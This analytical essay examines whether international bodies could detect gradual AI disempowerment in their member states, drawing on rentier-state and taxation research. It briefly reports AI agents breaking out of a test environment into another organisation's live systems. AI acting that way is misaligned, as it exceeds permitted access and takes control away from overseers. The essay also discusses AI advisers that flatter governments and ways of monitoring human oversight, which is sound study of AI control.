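# Whether international bodies can detect AI disempowerment in their own member states

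## The argument and its premises

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over their economies, cultures and governments step by step, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work and judgement that those institutions now need from people. In this scenario, firms, ministries and households each hand a little more work and decision-making to AI because it is cheaper or works better. At some point people can no longer control the result, even though no AI has seized power.

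Governments usually respond to slow problems that cross borders by setting up international bodies to monitor them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews national economic policy, and treaty committees examine human rights records. The United Nations has also had a scientific panel on AI since 2025. Such a body may struggle to detect gradual disempowerment, because the states it would have to report on also fund it and supply its information. Disempowerment might also remove those states' reasons for wanting to know about it.

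### Control on purpose and alignment through need

The standard statement of the hypothesis is *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. They observe that economies, cultures and states give people a good deal of what they want, without claiming that these institutions do so completely or justly. They call this "alignment", a word AI researchers normally use for whether a model does what people want, and ask what keeps it in place.

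Institutions stay aligned with people's interests partly through deliberate control, as when voters remove governments, consumers boycott companies or workers strike. Institutions also need people in order to function. A government that depends on taxes from skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has a reason to stay on tolerable terms with their families. Even a totalitarian state needs human police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues call the alignment that comes from deliberate control explicit and the alignment that comes from this dependence implicit. They suspect that implicit alignment may matter more for states than elections do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen it absent.

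They argue that AI weakens both kinds, and the economy is the clearest example. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. People can spend mainly because they can do useful work. If AI systems did that work instead, most people would lose their wages and, with them, their say over what the economy produces. The state would draw its revenue from AI profits, and software would take over much of the policing and the drafting of laws. Elections might still happen, but a government would lose much less by ignoring voters, and a strike would not threaten an employer who could replace the workers overnight.

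Remedies in one area can make matters worse in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it restores household incomes, but citizens then depend on the state for their living and it no longer needs them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to politics.

The argument covers two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Growth is strong, public services run well and crime is low. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy, for instance because AI operations outbid them for land and energy, or they live under laws too complex for any human to follow. International organisations already collect statistics that would reveal hunger, but relative disempowerment could look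 like success in those same statistics.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes disempowerment from ordinary delegation, in which people hand over decisions but can still change the objectives and the rules. The existential concern arises when they permanently lose that ability. A monitor therefore has a limited period in which to give a useful warning. Early on, the process looks much like ordinary delegation, and once people can no longer change the objectives and the rules, nobody is left who can act on a correct report.

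### What a monitoring body takes from its members

A monitoring body is an international organisation, treaty committee or expert panel that states have set up to assess conditions in or across countries. Many of these bodies have a secretariat, a permanent staff that does the daily work, while member states govern. The members fund the body and appoint, or at least nominate, many of the people who sit on it. They also supply much of its data, often as reports about themselves, and in many cases have a say in whether its results are published.

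International bodies vary in how much they rely on their members for information. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, compared monitoring arrangements across finance, trade, arms control, human rights and the environment, and found that few treaty organisations gather their information entirely on their own. The IMF was one of the strong monitors, with a large budget and staff who travelled to national capitals to examine financial records. But the host government helped to arrange the visit, and at the time the IMF usually kept the results private. Most human rights treaty bodies rarely did more than collect governments' reports on themselves.

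An international body can also rely on its member states in one way without relying on them in another. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

### The six premises

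The argument that such a body would miss gradual disempowerment in its own members runs as follows.

1. AI lowers state dependence: a government's need for its citizens' taxes, labour, military service and compliance.
2. Lower state dependence lowers responsiveness: the degree to which what a government does changes when what its citizens want changes.
3. Monitoring bodies rely on their member states for money, appointments, data and permission to publish.
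4. Less responsive states have less incentive to let a monitoring body find the process.
5. They also have less capacity to find it, partly because AI produces the analysis they would use to look for it.
6. Member states fail together, so they do not correct one another.

Therefore the monitoring body misses the process.

Detection here means gathering data, interpreting them, agreeing on what they show, and publishing a finding that AI disempowerment is under way in a named state or group of states. An international body therefore also "misses" disempowerment if its secretariat privately knows it is under way but cannot publish that finding.

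Only one of premises 4 and 5 has to hold for the conclusion to follow. One is about incentives, where a government could find out what is happening but prefers that nobody does. The other is about capacity, where a government may be willing to look but still find nothing.

Both routes of the argument need premises 3 and 6. If a monitoring body had its own money, freedom to publish and independent sources (information it can obtain and use without the consent of the state concerned), a reluctant or blind member would hinder it only slightly. If some members stayed alert, they could fund the work and press for a finding about the others. A critic can therefore defeat the argument by refuting either premise, but would have to refute both routes if the premises stand.

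Premises 1 and 2 support the argument indirectly, by explaining why states would become less responsive, as premise 4 requires. The capacity route depends on them much less. A government that is responsive to its voters can still rely on AI systems for its statistics and briefing papers, and lose the ability to notice what those systems leave out. Evidence against premise 2 would therefore weaken the incentive route but leave most of the capacity route intact.

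Having two routes to the conclusion can make it more likely. In an example with invented numbers, premises 3 and 6 each have a 70% chance of being true, premises 4 and 5 each have a 50% chance, and all four are independent. The chance that at least one route is open is 1 − (0.5 × 0.5), or 75%, so the conclusion has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 37%. With only one route, it would be about 25%. But independence is doubtful, because the same spread of AI through government drives both routes. If premises 4 and 5 are either both true or both false, the second route adds nothing and the probability is again about 25%.

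The argument has a further gap. Premises 4 and 5 are comparative (less incentive, less capacity), but the conclusion is absolute. Governments have never had much incentive to advertise their own abuses, and human rights bodies learn of many of them anyway, largely, as Dai found, through victims and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The conclusion follows only if the loss of incentive or capacity is large enough to keep these bodies from making a finding they would otherwise have made, and the size of that loss cannot be deduced from the premises.

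### What the literature contains and what it does not

Premises 1 and 2 come from Kulveit and colleagues, who point to states that live on oil revenue as a preview. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI output, repeats the reasoning and concludes that governments should pass such a tax early, while they still have a reason to care. Both papers rely on history and analogy, and neither measures a fall in responsiveness caused by AI.

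The 2025 paper makes no claim about international monitoring bodies. It does ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answers "Not necessarily", reasoning that pressure on one part of society spills over into the others. It also calls for researchers to develop measures of human influence and says that limits on AI will depend on international coordination. The argument that a treaty committee or a UN panel would fail to see the process in its own member states is an extension of the paper's work.

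Older literature, including Dai's comparison, supports premise 3, but the trend has been mixed. *The Rising Authority of International Organisations* (2017), from the German research institute GIGA, reported that international organisations had become less dependent on control by individual member states over the preceding decades. But an organisation that no single government can block still needs its members as a group to keep paying and cooperating. The paper's finding is therefore a good reply to the worry that one disempowered state could silence a monitor, but it does little to address the worry that most member states could do so if they were disempowered. This makes the argument rely more on premise 6.

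The nearest published basis for premise 4 is again Dai, who wrote about treaties in general, not AI. Dai argues that states invest in monitoring when they, or people they want to protect, would be the victims of a violation. Creditor governments want the IMF to watch debtors because their loans are at risk. When the victims are a state's own citizens, as in human rights treaties, the state has little reason to fund detection or help publicise the findings.

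Dai then asks whether victims can easily tell that they have been harmed and by whom. A prisoner whom the police have beaten knows both, but someone whose vote has slowly stopped mattering may not know either, particularly if their income is rising. In Dai's scheme, NGOs have to detect and publicize the problem themselves when the state has no interest in monitoring and the victims are badly placed to do it. Gradual disempowerment seems to fit this case, though Dai did not apply the theory to it.

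Some recent work supports the capacity route, all of it about national governments. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that automated systems can keep rulers from seeing the effects of their own policies. Its example is a system that raised debts against welfare recipients on the presumption that its calculations were correct. Poor people had to prove it wrong, and most could not. Ministers heard little of the harm until its scale forced a Royal Commission. Because that public inquiry did eventually reveal the harm, the case is better evidence that detection can be long delayed than that it can fail permanently.

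The problem also extends beyond any one ministry. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned in its preliminary report that most member states depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. None of this yet shows that an international secretariat would share its members' inability to detect disempowerment. That claim is part of extending the argument to international bodies.

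Premise 6 is the most open to challenge of the six. Kulveit and colleagues describe the eventual loss of influence as global because a state that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind rivals that don't. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they assume a fairly uniform rollout across countries whose institutions differ sharply, and expects the countries' paths to diverge. The European Union has strict AI law and a tradition of protecting workers, China's ruling party tightly controls deployment, and the United States relies on voluntary measures.

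He adds that the 2025 paper describes only feedback that makes things worse and very little organised resistance, although new machinery has provoked revolt before, as when English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. If he is right, some members of a monitoring body would stay alert longer than others, and the process would involve much more open conflict than the word "gradual" suggests.

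The criticism is fair, but it misses a passage where Kulveit and colleagues consider uneven adoption and worry that the most powerful economies could end up in the states with the most disempowered populations. Premise 6 would then be false as stated, because some members could still see the problem. But those members may have the least money to give and the least influence over what the body publishes.

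The closest thing to a measured precedent comes from research on democracy. In *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership*, Debre and Sommerer (2023) found that in many international organisations, members' drift towards autocracy did not yet endanger democratic majorities. Some organisations that had once been wholly democratic no longer were, because several European and Latin American members had backslid. Political decline has therefore reached members at different times, and premise 6 needs a reason why AI would be different. The best candidate is that governments will share the same suppliers. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Governments with little else in common may therefore come to rely on the same few systems and be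 exposed to the same errors.

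## Whether a state that needs its citizens less also answers to them less

Premise 1, that AI will make states depend less on their citizens, is a forecast that nobody can check yet. Premise 2, that lower dependence makes governments less responsive, is a causal claim that can already be studied in countries that sell oil. Some of their governments have needed their citizens' taxes less for decades, and political scientists have argued for almost as long about how oil revenue has affected their politics.

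### What citizens supply now

Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI could end citizens' contributions to the state through taxes, the security apparatus and the legal system.

Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced more inclusive institutions to rulers' need for money and soldiers. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. If most taxable income came from AI, a finance ministry might gain more from a new data centre than from a new school.

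Somebody would still own the AI systems, though. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay criticising the paper, accepts that people would stop earning wages but predicts that the income would go to the small fraction who own capital. If so, the state would still depend on some of its citizens, but far fewer, and Premise 1 is easier to defend if it claims only that.

States also need soldiers and police to hold power by force. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and if a government does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would leave fewer people able to refuse. They might also let a government predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on officials, which would weaken revolt as the citizens' last resort.

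The legal system relies on human judgement. Legislators write the laws, judges interpret them, and officials decide how strictly to apply them in each case. AI could take over drafting, interpretation and even some rulings. This would affect citizens' bargaining power less than changes in the other two channels, since a judge's discretion gives most citizens no hold over the government. But if laws became too complex to follow, people could lose the ability to use them against the state without an AI system's help.

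Oil revenue closes the first channel, taxation, but leaves the other two mostly open, so oil states are a useful test of the tax argument but provide little evidence about the rest.

### What oil did to governments

A rentier state gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens' work. The economist Hazem Beblawi added that only a few people in such a state produce the wealth, while the majority distribute or use it. An economy run largely by AI would also fit that description.

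Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 to 10, with 10 as the most democratic, and estimated this equation:

regime = a + b₁(oil) + b₂(minerals) + b₃(log income) + b₄(Muslim share of population) + b₅(OECD membership) + b₆(regime five years earlier) + year effects

"Oil" is the value of fuel exports as a percentage of national output five years earlier. Because the equation includes the earlier regime score, b₁ measures how far oil moves a country from that score. Ross put b₁ at about −0.035. Fuel exports worth 45% of output, roughly the level of Kuwait or Nigeria in the 1990s, would therefore lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. The theory predicts this because farming employs many people and most of its revenue goes to private sellers.

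Ross then tried to find out how oil does this. Governments with oil money may tax people less, so that people demand less in return. They may also spend more on patronage, crowd out independent groups, or buy more repression. He added a measure of each possible cause to the equation and checked how much of the oil effect it absorbed. The share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes absorbed 17%, government consumption 7%, and military spending 6%, though the statistical evidence for military spending was weaker.

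On these figures, taxation accounts for about a sixth of the oil effect. The effect of taxation was statistically significant when Ross measured taxes one year before the regime score, but not when he measured them two or three years before. He concluded that people respond to a tax rise right away or not at all. This is weak evidence that taxation sustains representation over the long run.

The case studies Ross collected are mixed. In Kuwait and Qatar, the discovery of oil made rulers less accountable to merchants. In Jordan, foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell in the 1980s, and pressure for political representation grew. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes there had produced revolts but no push for democracy.

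The Shah of Iran's government spent much of its oil wealth on the military before 1979, but a revolution overthrew it anyway. Oil had freed the Shah from depending on taxpayers, but he still needed soldiers who would obey him. The most distinctive part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that AI might remove that need too, which no rentier state has ever done.

### The dispute over cause

Oil states might be undemocratic for reasons that predate their oil. Ross reported some evidence for this in a footnote. Oil no longer had a statistically significant effect on democracy when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself over time.

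Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that lasting differences between countries, which earlier studies had failed to control for, could explain the whole correlation between resource reliance and authoritarianism. They built datasets going back as far as 1800 and tested whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found that pattern in only eight of 53 resource-reliant countries. The relationship ran the other way in 19, and the results were inconclusive in 26.

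Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, where they reanalysed the same data and made two objections. One was that Haber and Menaldo had looked at oil countries without a control group. Oil countries did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy in the same period.

The other objection was about timing. Until the late 1960s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross found the same break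 when they used fixed effects to control for lasting differences between countries.

The size of the effect is much less certain and depends heavily on the year chosen for the break. With a break in 1980, a one-standard-deviation rise in oil income ($2,618 per person) lowered a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years. With a break in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. However, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of them.

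Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because a theory about governments that live on oil money should hold only once governments receive the money. If oil had little political effect while companies kept the profits, then by the same reasoning AI profits would create a rentier state only where the government could tax or own them. A country whose firms rent AI from abroad might lose income tax revenue and gain little to replace it. Its government would be poorer, and possibly more eager to collect whatever its citizens could still pay. At least where taxes are concerned, premise 1 fits the few states that host large AI companies better than it fits most members of an international body.

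### Norway

In 1995 Norway's fuel exports were worth 13.5% of its national output, which placed it next to Syria and Iran in Ross's ranking of oil-reliant states. Yet Norway stayed a democracy, and Ross discerned no anti-democratic effect from large oil discoveries there, in Britain or in the United States.

His model partly accounts for this, because oil also makes countries richer and richer countries tend to be more democratic. In his example, a country of 20 million people finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. It loses 0.93 points on the 10-point scale if its income was $800 per person beforehand, but only 0.16 if its income was $8,000.

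Citing several other studies, Andersen and Ross say that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no average effect on existing democracies. This is awkward for premise 2, which has to cover rich democracies. These are likely to be among the heavier users of AI, and they give substantial funding to international organisations. The oil record suggests that autocrats stay in power longer when their revenue doesn't depend on their citizens, but it gives little reason to think that an established democracy with such revenue stops responding to its citizens.

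A defender of the premise can answer that Norway still needs its citizens to pay income tax, work in the ministries and serve in the army. Oil replaced only part of what they supply, and AI could replace much more. The regime scores also measure institutions such as elections, not whether policy follows public opinion, so a country might become modestly less responsive and still keep a top score.

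Both answers are reasonable, but they also weaken the evidence for the premise. If Norway does not count against the premise because oil replaced too little, then Kuwait is weaker evidence for it too.

### Whether people demand more when the state taxes them

Oil changes many things in a country at once, but field experiments can isolate one step in the argument by testing whether taxation makes people ask more of their government.

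*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The campaign reached a randomly chosen set of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. For most residents, it was the first time the state had registered them or asked them for a formal tax. The share who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%.

The country had postponed its elections indefinitely, so Weigel could not use voting to measure participation. As he explained on a World Bank blog, he worked with the provincial government to set up town hall meetings and forms on which residents could evaluate the government. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighbourhoods, an increase of 31%. Weigel found that the average citizen gave up the equivalent of a day's household income to take part, and that people in taxed neighbourhoods spent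 43% more than the others. Residents of taxed neighbourhoods also came to think that the government had more revenue, lost less of it and had a greater duty to provide public goods.

Almost nine in ten people in the taxed neighbourhoods did not pay, so some of the effect may come from being registered and asked to pay. If so, a state that sent every citizen a tax bill, however small, might keep some of the benefit even when it no longer needed the money.

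An earlier experiment in Indonesia, reported in *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013), directly compared taxes with windfalls among 1,863 citizens during a public awareness campaign. People were more motivated to monitor and punish their government when they paid taxes, according to a summary by the Center for Global Development, which hosted a talk on the work. Other researchers reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced seven of its eight claims, according to FORRT, a project that records replications. The ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, considers the overall evidence for such an effect considerable and says it spans many settings and methods.

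Alvarado et al. (2024) complicate the explanation with a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. They tested whether accountability depends less on where money comes from than on what people know about it and whether they feel it is theirs. They varied whether people heard that local revenue came from taxes or from mining, and how much people felt the money was theirs, while keeping the size of the budget the same. It was easier to create a sense of ownership over taxes than over mining fees, but people who knew little about the taxes they paid also felt less ownership of them.

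If a government told its citizens that AI profits belong to them, some might watch that money as closely as they watch their taxes. But AI profits would look more like mining fees than a deduction from a payslip, which could make citizens less likely to watch them.

None of these experiments fully tests premise 2, because they measure what citizens demand and the premise is about what governments do. In Kananga, the government had agreed in advance to hold the meetings. The experiment there also introduced a tax to people who had never paid one, whereas AI would slowly remove taxes from people who have voted and complained all their lives. Their habits of voting and complaining might fade along with the taxes or last for generations afterward.

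### Elections and resistance

Voters in a democracy can remove a government regardless of how it raises money. Pensioners already supply little labour and no military service, but politicians court them because they vote. If votes alone are enough to keep a government accountable, the link between taxation and representation matters much less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and premise 2 fails for democracies.

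One reply is that politicians might turn to AI systems for advice on what to legislate, how to word it and even what existing law means, until voters were choosing between people who no longer made the decisions. A more basic reply is that elections bind governments because people enforce them. Officials count the votes, judges settle disputes, and soldiers refuse to keep a defeated leader in office. Pensioners' votes count partly because the state still needs people of working age to do this legal and security work.

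The case for premise 2 in a democracy therefore rests on the security and legal channels. The premise is plausible for those channels but untested, because oil never closed them and the taxation experiments did not study them.

Jedlička accepts the earlier critics' question of whether the state would stop listening as a separate one, and asks why citizens would let it happen. He thinks the gradual scenarios wrongly treat technology as developing by its own logic while society only adapts. He argues that people respond to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, even if its finances are sound. In the same way, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise, strike or vote against it long before it could do so, and others will organise to defend it. Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by the expectation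 of powerful AI, possibly before the technology arrives.

His point about timing is important because people who resist early do so while the state still needs their taxes and service, when they have the most leverage. The argument for gradual disempowerment is strongest if nobody objects until it is too late, which is a lot to assume when the public is already arguing about AI.

Early resistance can still fail, however, and it may be weakest in the relative form of disempowerment, where incomes rise and services improve, because people rarely strike over a loss they haven't felt. Jedlička's argument therefore gives more reason to expect conflict than to expect citizens to win. Conflict would help a monitoring body whoever wins, because strikes, arrests and banned demonstrations leave evidence that a quiet shift in influence does not.

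### Whether rulers lose power too

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* largely accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence, and asks why the few dozen people who lead the dominant states and the leading AI companies would lose it as well. The essay argues that this is hard to imagine unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it does not do what people want. If AI is aligned, these leaders can ask it where events are heading and get a truthful answer, and there are few enough of them to agree to stop. The essayist guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

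A reply in the comments, apparently by Kulveit, disputes this picture of leadership. It argues that a large institution's AI systems would serve the institution's interests over those of its nominal leader, because large institutions are not simply tools of the people who head them. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though the monarchy has lost almost all of the considerable say it once had over the money. A president might likewise keep the title and approve whatever the systems put forward. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that.

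The essayist answered by asking why leaders would not see this coming and change the systems' goals. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave up power knowing what had happened to their predecessors. Because these rulers knew they were losing power, the history of monarchy is weak evidence that a ruler could lose it without noticing.

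The essay contains a better explanation of how leaders might fail to notice. Companies may find that truthful AI makes them look bad, and governments may prefer systems that flatter their motives and justify what they already want to do. Leaders would then have no adviser to warn them. The essayist finds this more convincing than expected but still thinks it unlikely, because officials and company staff have strong reasons of their own to want accurate answers.

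The dispute leaves two versions of gradual disempowerment, with opposite implications for monitoring. In one, *rulers gain* because officials and the owners of AI companies take over the influence that citizens lose. Leaders may understand what is happening, and they benefit from it, so they have good reason to obstruct an international body that tries to detect it. Premise 4, which says that less responsive states have less incentive to allow a finding, is strongest in this version.

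In the other version, rulers lose power too. Ministers sign decisions they cannot understand or change, and real control passes to systems that no person directs. A leader in this position has a selfish motive to find out. Premise 4 becomes weak, and the argument has to rely on premise 5, that governments lose the capacity to see what is happening. Even so, the leader may want to keep the findings secret, since a public report would reveal the weakness to rivals.

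The evidence is much better for the version in which rulers gain. Oil money helped autocrats stay in power, at least after 1980, and nothing in that record shows a ruler losing control to the machinery of his own state. Rulers could also gain at their citizens' expense first and then lose control themselves, in which case they would obstruct monitors early on and need them later.

The essayist suggests postponing most work on the problem until it begins to appear, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. That depends on somebody detecting the process early and announcing it, but where rulers gain from it, the governments best placed to do these things would prefer that nobody did either.

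## What would count as detecting it

An international body could have evidence of gradual disempowerment in its figures for years without detecting it. For example, a finance ministry might report that taxes on people make up a shrinking share of public revenue. This counts as detection only after analysts connect the figure with AI and with a loss of influence, the body's experts or member states accept the connection, and the body publishes it under the country's name.

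### Four steps to a finding

A body can succeed at one of the four steps of detection (gathering, interpreting, agreeing and publishing) and fail at the next.

Detection fails at the information-gathering stage when nobody collects the relevant figures or when a government withholds them. Governments can easily withhold figures from the human rights committees in Dai's comparison.

Interpretation fails when the same data fit several explanations. In 2005 the political scientist Martin Gilens published an analysis of almost 2,000 proposed policies, examining how closely American policy follows the wishes of richer and poorer citizens. Political scientists were still disputing in 2026 whether his data could answer that question.

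People who accept the data may still fail to agree on a sentence describing them. If the body works by consensus, one member can block the sentence or weaken it in negotiation until it commits nobody to anything.

A body can also complete the first three steps and then keep the result private, as the IMF usually did at the time of Dai's study. This can still be useful if the government that receives the result wants to act on it, as a debtor trying to avoid a crisis might. But a government told privately about disempowerment would have little reason to act, and the citizens who had lost influence would never hear of the result.

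Small weaknesses at each step add up. If a body had an 80% chance of success at each of the four steps, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four only about 41% of the time.

### Warnings and findings

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and reached another organisation's live systems, and how a UN-mandated expert panel called the incident an early warning of one route to loss of human control. The warning concerned a technology and an incident at one company, so no government had to answer for it.

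To count as detection, a finding has to name a state, or a group of states narrow enough that readers can tell which governments are in it. It might read: "Since 2031, voters in Country A have been unable to change welfare policy, because ministers can no longer alter the AI systems that set it." Country A can dispute this, and the finding could be wrong. A general warning can be true and useful, but members have little reason to block it. If general warnings counted as detection, a body could claim success without ever reporting on a member.

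### Conditions that look similar

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* places human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but concedes that people have to make value judgements about which kinds of influence matter. A single score would also not show how influence is spread among people.

To be useful before the loss becomes permanent, a monitoring body has to look for a decline in influence that AI is causing and that is getting harder to reverse. Several better-known conditions resemble this.

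In democratic backsliding, leaders weaken the courts, the press or the electoral authority, usually through decisions that can be dated and attributed to particular people. Disempowerment can happen without changing any of these institutions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which elections continue and representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. Democracy indices would register such a shift much less readily than an attack on the courts.

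Capture by a human elite is harder to distinguish from AI disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can gain control at its people's expense, but also that several parties can lose control at once. A monitor could therefore try to find out whose wishes still predict what the state does. If policy follows the wishes of a few company owners, an elite has captured the state, but if it follows nobody's wishes, control may have passed to the AI systems.

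Capture can also be the form of gradual disempowerment in which rulers gain. But capture can happen without AI, as when a sugar lobby buys itself a subsidy, so the monitor would have to show that the elite could ignore citizens because AI had replaced what citizens used to supply.

Inequality concerns how a country shares out income and wealth, and it can change independently of how much influence citizens have. A state that taxed AI profits and paid everybody the same generous income might have low inequality and powerless citizens. Workers in a very unequal country still have influence if its mines or hospitals cannot run without them, because they can strike.

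A weak administration cannot carry out what voters or ministers decide, so it fails to build roads or collect taxes. Under disempowerment, the administration may carry out decisions extremely well, but citizens cannot change them.

Citizens may also delegate work to AI by choice and remain able to take it back. Figures on AI use do not separate this from disempowerment. The online essay *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that people who let AI write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, also distinguishes deference from disempowerment.

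Rosenbacke's definition of control gives a usable test. Somebody must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse the decision, and must have something to lose if they don't. A tax office with such people has delegated its work but kept control, even if AI does nearly all of the work.

If officials never object to an AI system's decisions, they may be approving them without looking, or the decisions may be right. The essay on measuring disempowerment suggests planting decisions that overseers ought to flag and checking whether they do. A commenter replied that such tests mostly catch the failures their designers expect. The tests can miss an official who spots the error but fears liability for acting on it.

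### Hard cases

Suppose a government follows an AI adviser on pensions. Voters like the results and re-elect the ministers responsible. After twelve years, the officials who understood the old system have retired, and nobody can run pensions without the adviser.

This counts as disempowerment even though voters are getting what they want, because their influence depends on whether the government would follow if they changed their minds. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists responsiveness and contestability (the ability to challenge a decision) as separate things that AI can weaken. In the pension case, the government may still look responsive, but voters can no longer challenge its decisions.

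AI disempowerment could become permanent in several ways. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that AI systems in control might not hand power back, that people might lack the skills to take it, and that removing the systems could be very costly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes an "irreversible entanglement", in which a country cannot separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse.

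Dependence on AI is not enough to count as disempowerment. No modern country could give up electricity, but relying on a power grid does not determine a country's pension rules. A stronger objection is that voters often limit their own power on purpose, for instance with a constitution or an independent central bank. But people who understand those arrangements can still undo them with a large enough majority. The voters in the pension example approved of the policy but never decided to give up the power to change it.

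A monitoring body could test whether a state can still change its pension policy without its AI system, even before voters want to change it. The body could have the ministry try to run pensions without the system for a month. If the ministry failed, the body could report that the state had lost this ability, and add that most voters approved of the current policy. The government would dislike such a finding, and many voters might too.

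A long-standing autocracy raises a different difficulty, because its citizens never had votes that counted. They did have indirect influence, since the ruler needed them as workers and police. If AI removed that need, they would lose this influence while every measure of democracy stayed at the bottom of its scale. An international body would have to look for other evidence, such as a ruler no longer making concessions after strikes.

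The definition is least clear for a small state that rents its AI from a foreign company. If the state's officials cannot change the system but the company's managers can, the state's citizens have lost influence to other people, which is closer to foreign capture than to AI disempowerment. If the managers cannot change the system either, it is a case of AI disempowerment, but the monitoring body would need access to the company to tell the two cases apart.

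### Why the signal is weak

Kulveit and colleagues note that there are no external reference points for measuring disempowerment. Part of the difficulty is finding countries to compare. Andersen and Ross could compare oil producers with countries that had little oil, but there may soon be no country with little AI. A monitor could then compare each country only with its own past, and much besides AI would have changed since then.

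Prosperity also makes the process harder to detect, since the usual statistics on incomes, crime and schooling can improve during relative disempowerment. Good figures used to be some evidence that a government was looking after people it needed. If AI meant that the government no longer needed them, the figures could stay good for other reasons, and analysts might still read them as a sign that it did.

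People might also file fewer of the petitions that human rights bodies rely on, because a loss of agency could, according to Boudreaux, feel like a convenience or a relief.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority. It suggests studies that follow the same systems over time. These would supply the missing comparison with the past, but they have to begin before the change does. The UN's scientific panel has noted the lack of long-run evidence.

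### An invented state

Maravia is an invented country with an elected government, and all the figures below are invented too. Over fifteen years, taxes on people fall from 75% of state revenue to 30%, and taxes on AI companies make up the difference.

| Indicator | Year 0 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of state revenue from taxes on people | 75% | 30% |
| Total state revenue after inflation (year 0 = 100) | 100 | 250 |
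| Election turnout | 66% | 73% |
| Median household income after inflation (year 0 = 100) | 100 | 160 |
| People satisfied with the government | 54% | 70% |
| Observers' verdict on elections | Free and fair | Free and fair |
| Income inequality (0 = equal, 100 = one person has everything) | 31 | 30 |
| Planted faulty AI decisions that officials reject | 80% | 25% |
| Time needed to restart benefit payments without AI | 2 weeks | Over a year |

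An international body that relied on the usual statistics would count Maravia as a success, because turnout, income and satisfaction have risen there, while inequality and assessments of its elections have barely changed.

People pay 75 units in tax in both year 0 and year 15, so the amount alone doesn't show that the government has come to depend less on their taxes. If they had stopped paying in year 0, the government would have lost three quarters of its budget. If they stopped in year 15, it would lose 30% of its 250 units and still have 175, far more than its entire budget in year 0.

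The tax share is the only common statistic in the table that signals a problem, but a gas discovery or a switch from income tax to company tax could produce the same fall. The fall is also evidence only for premise 1, that the state depends less on its citizens. An analyst who inferred from it that Maravia's government had stopped listening would be assuming premise 2 without evidence.

The last two rows come much closer to measuring influence, but governments do not routinely collect such figures. Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in policymaking and the security forces, as well as the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it.

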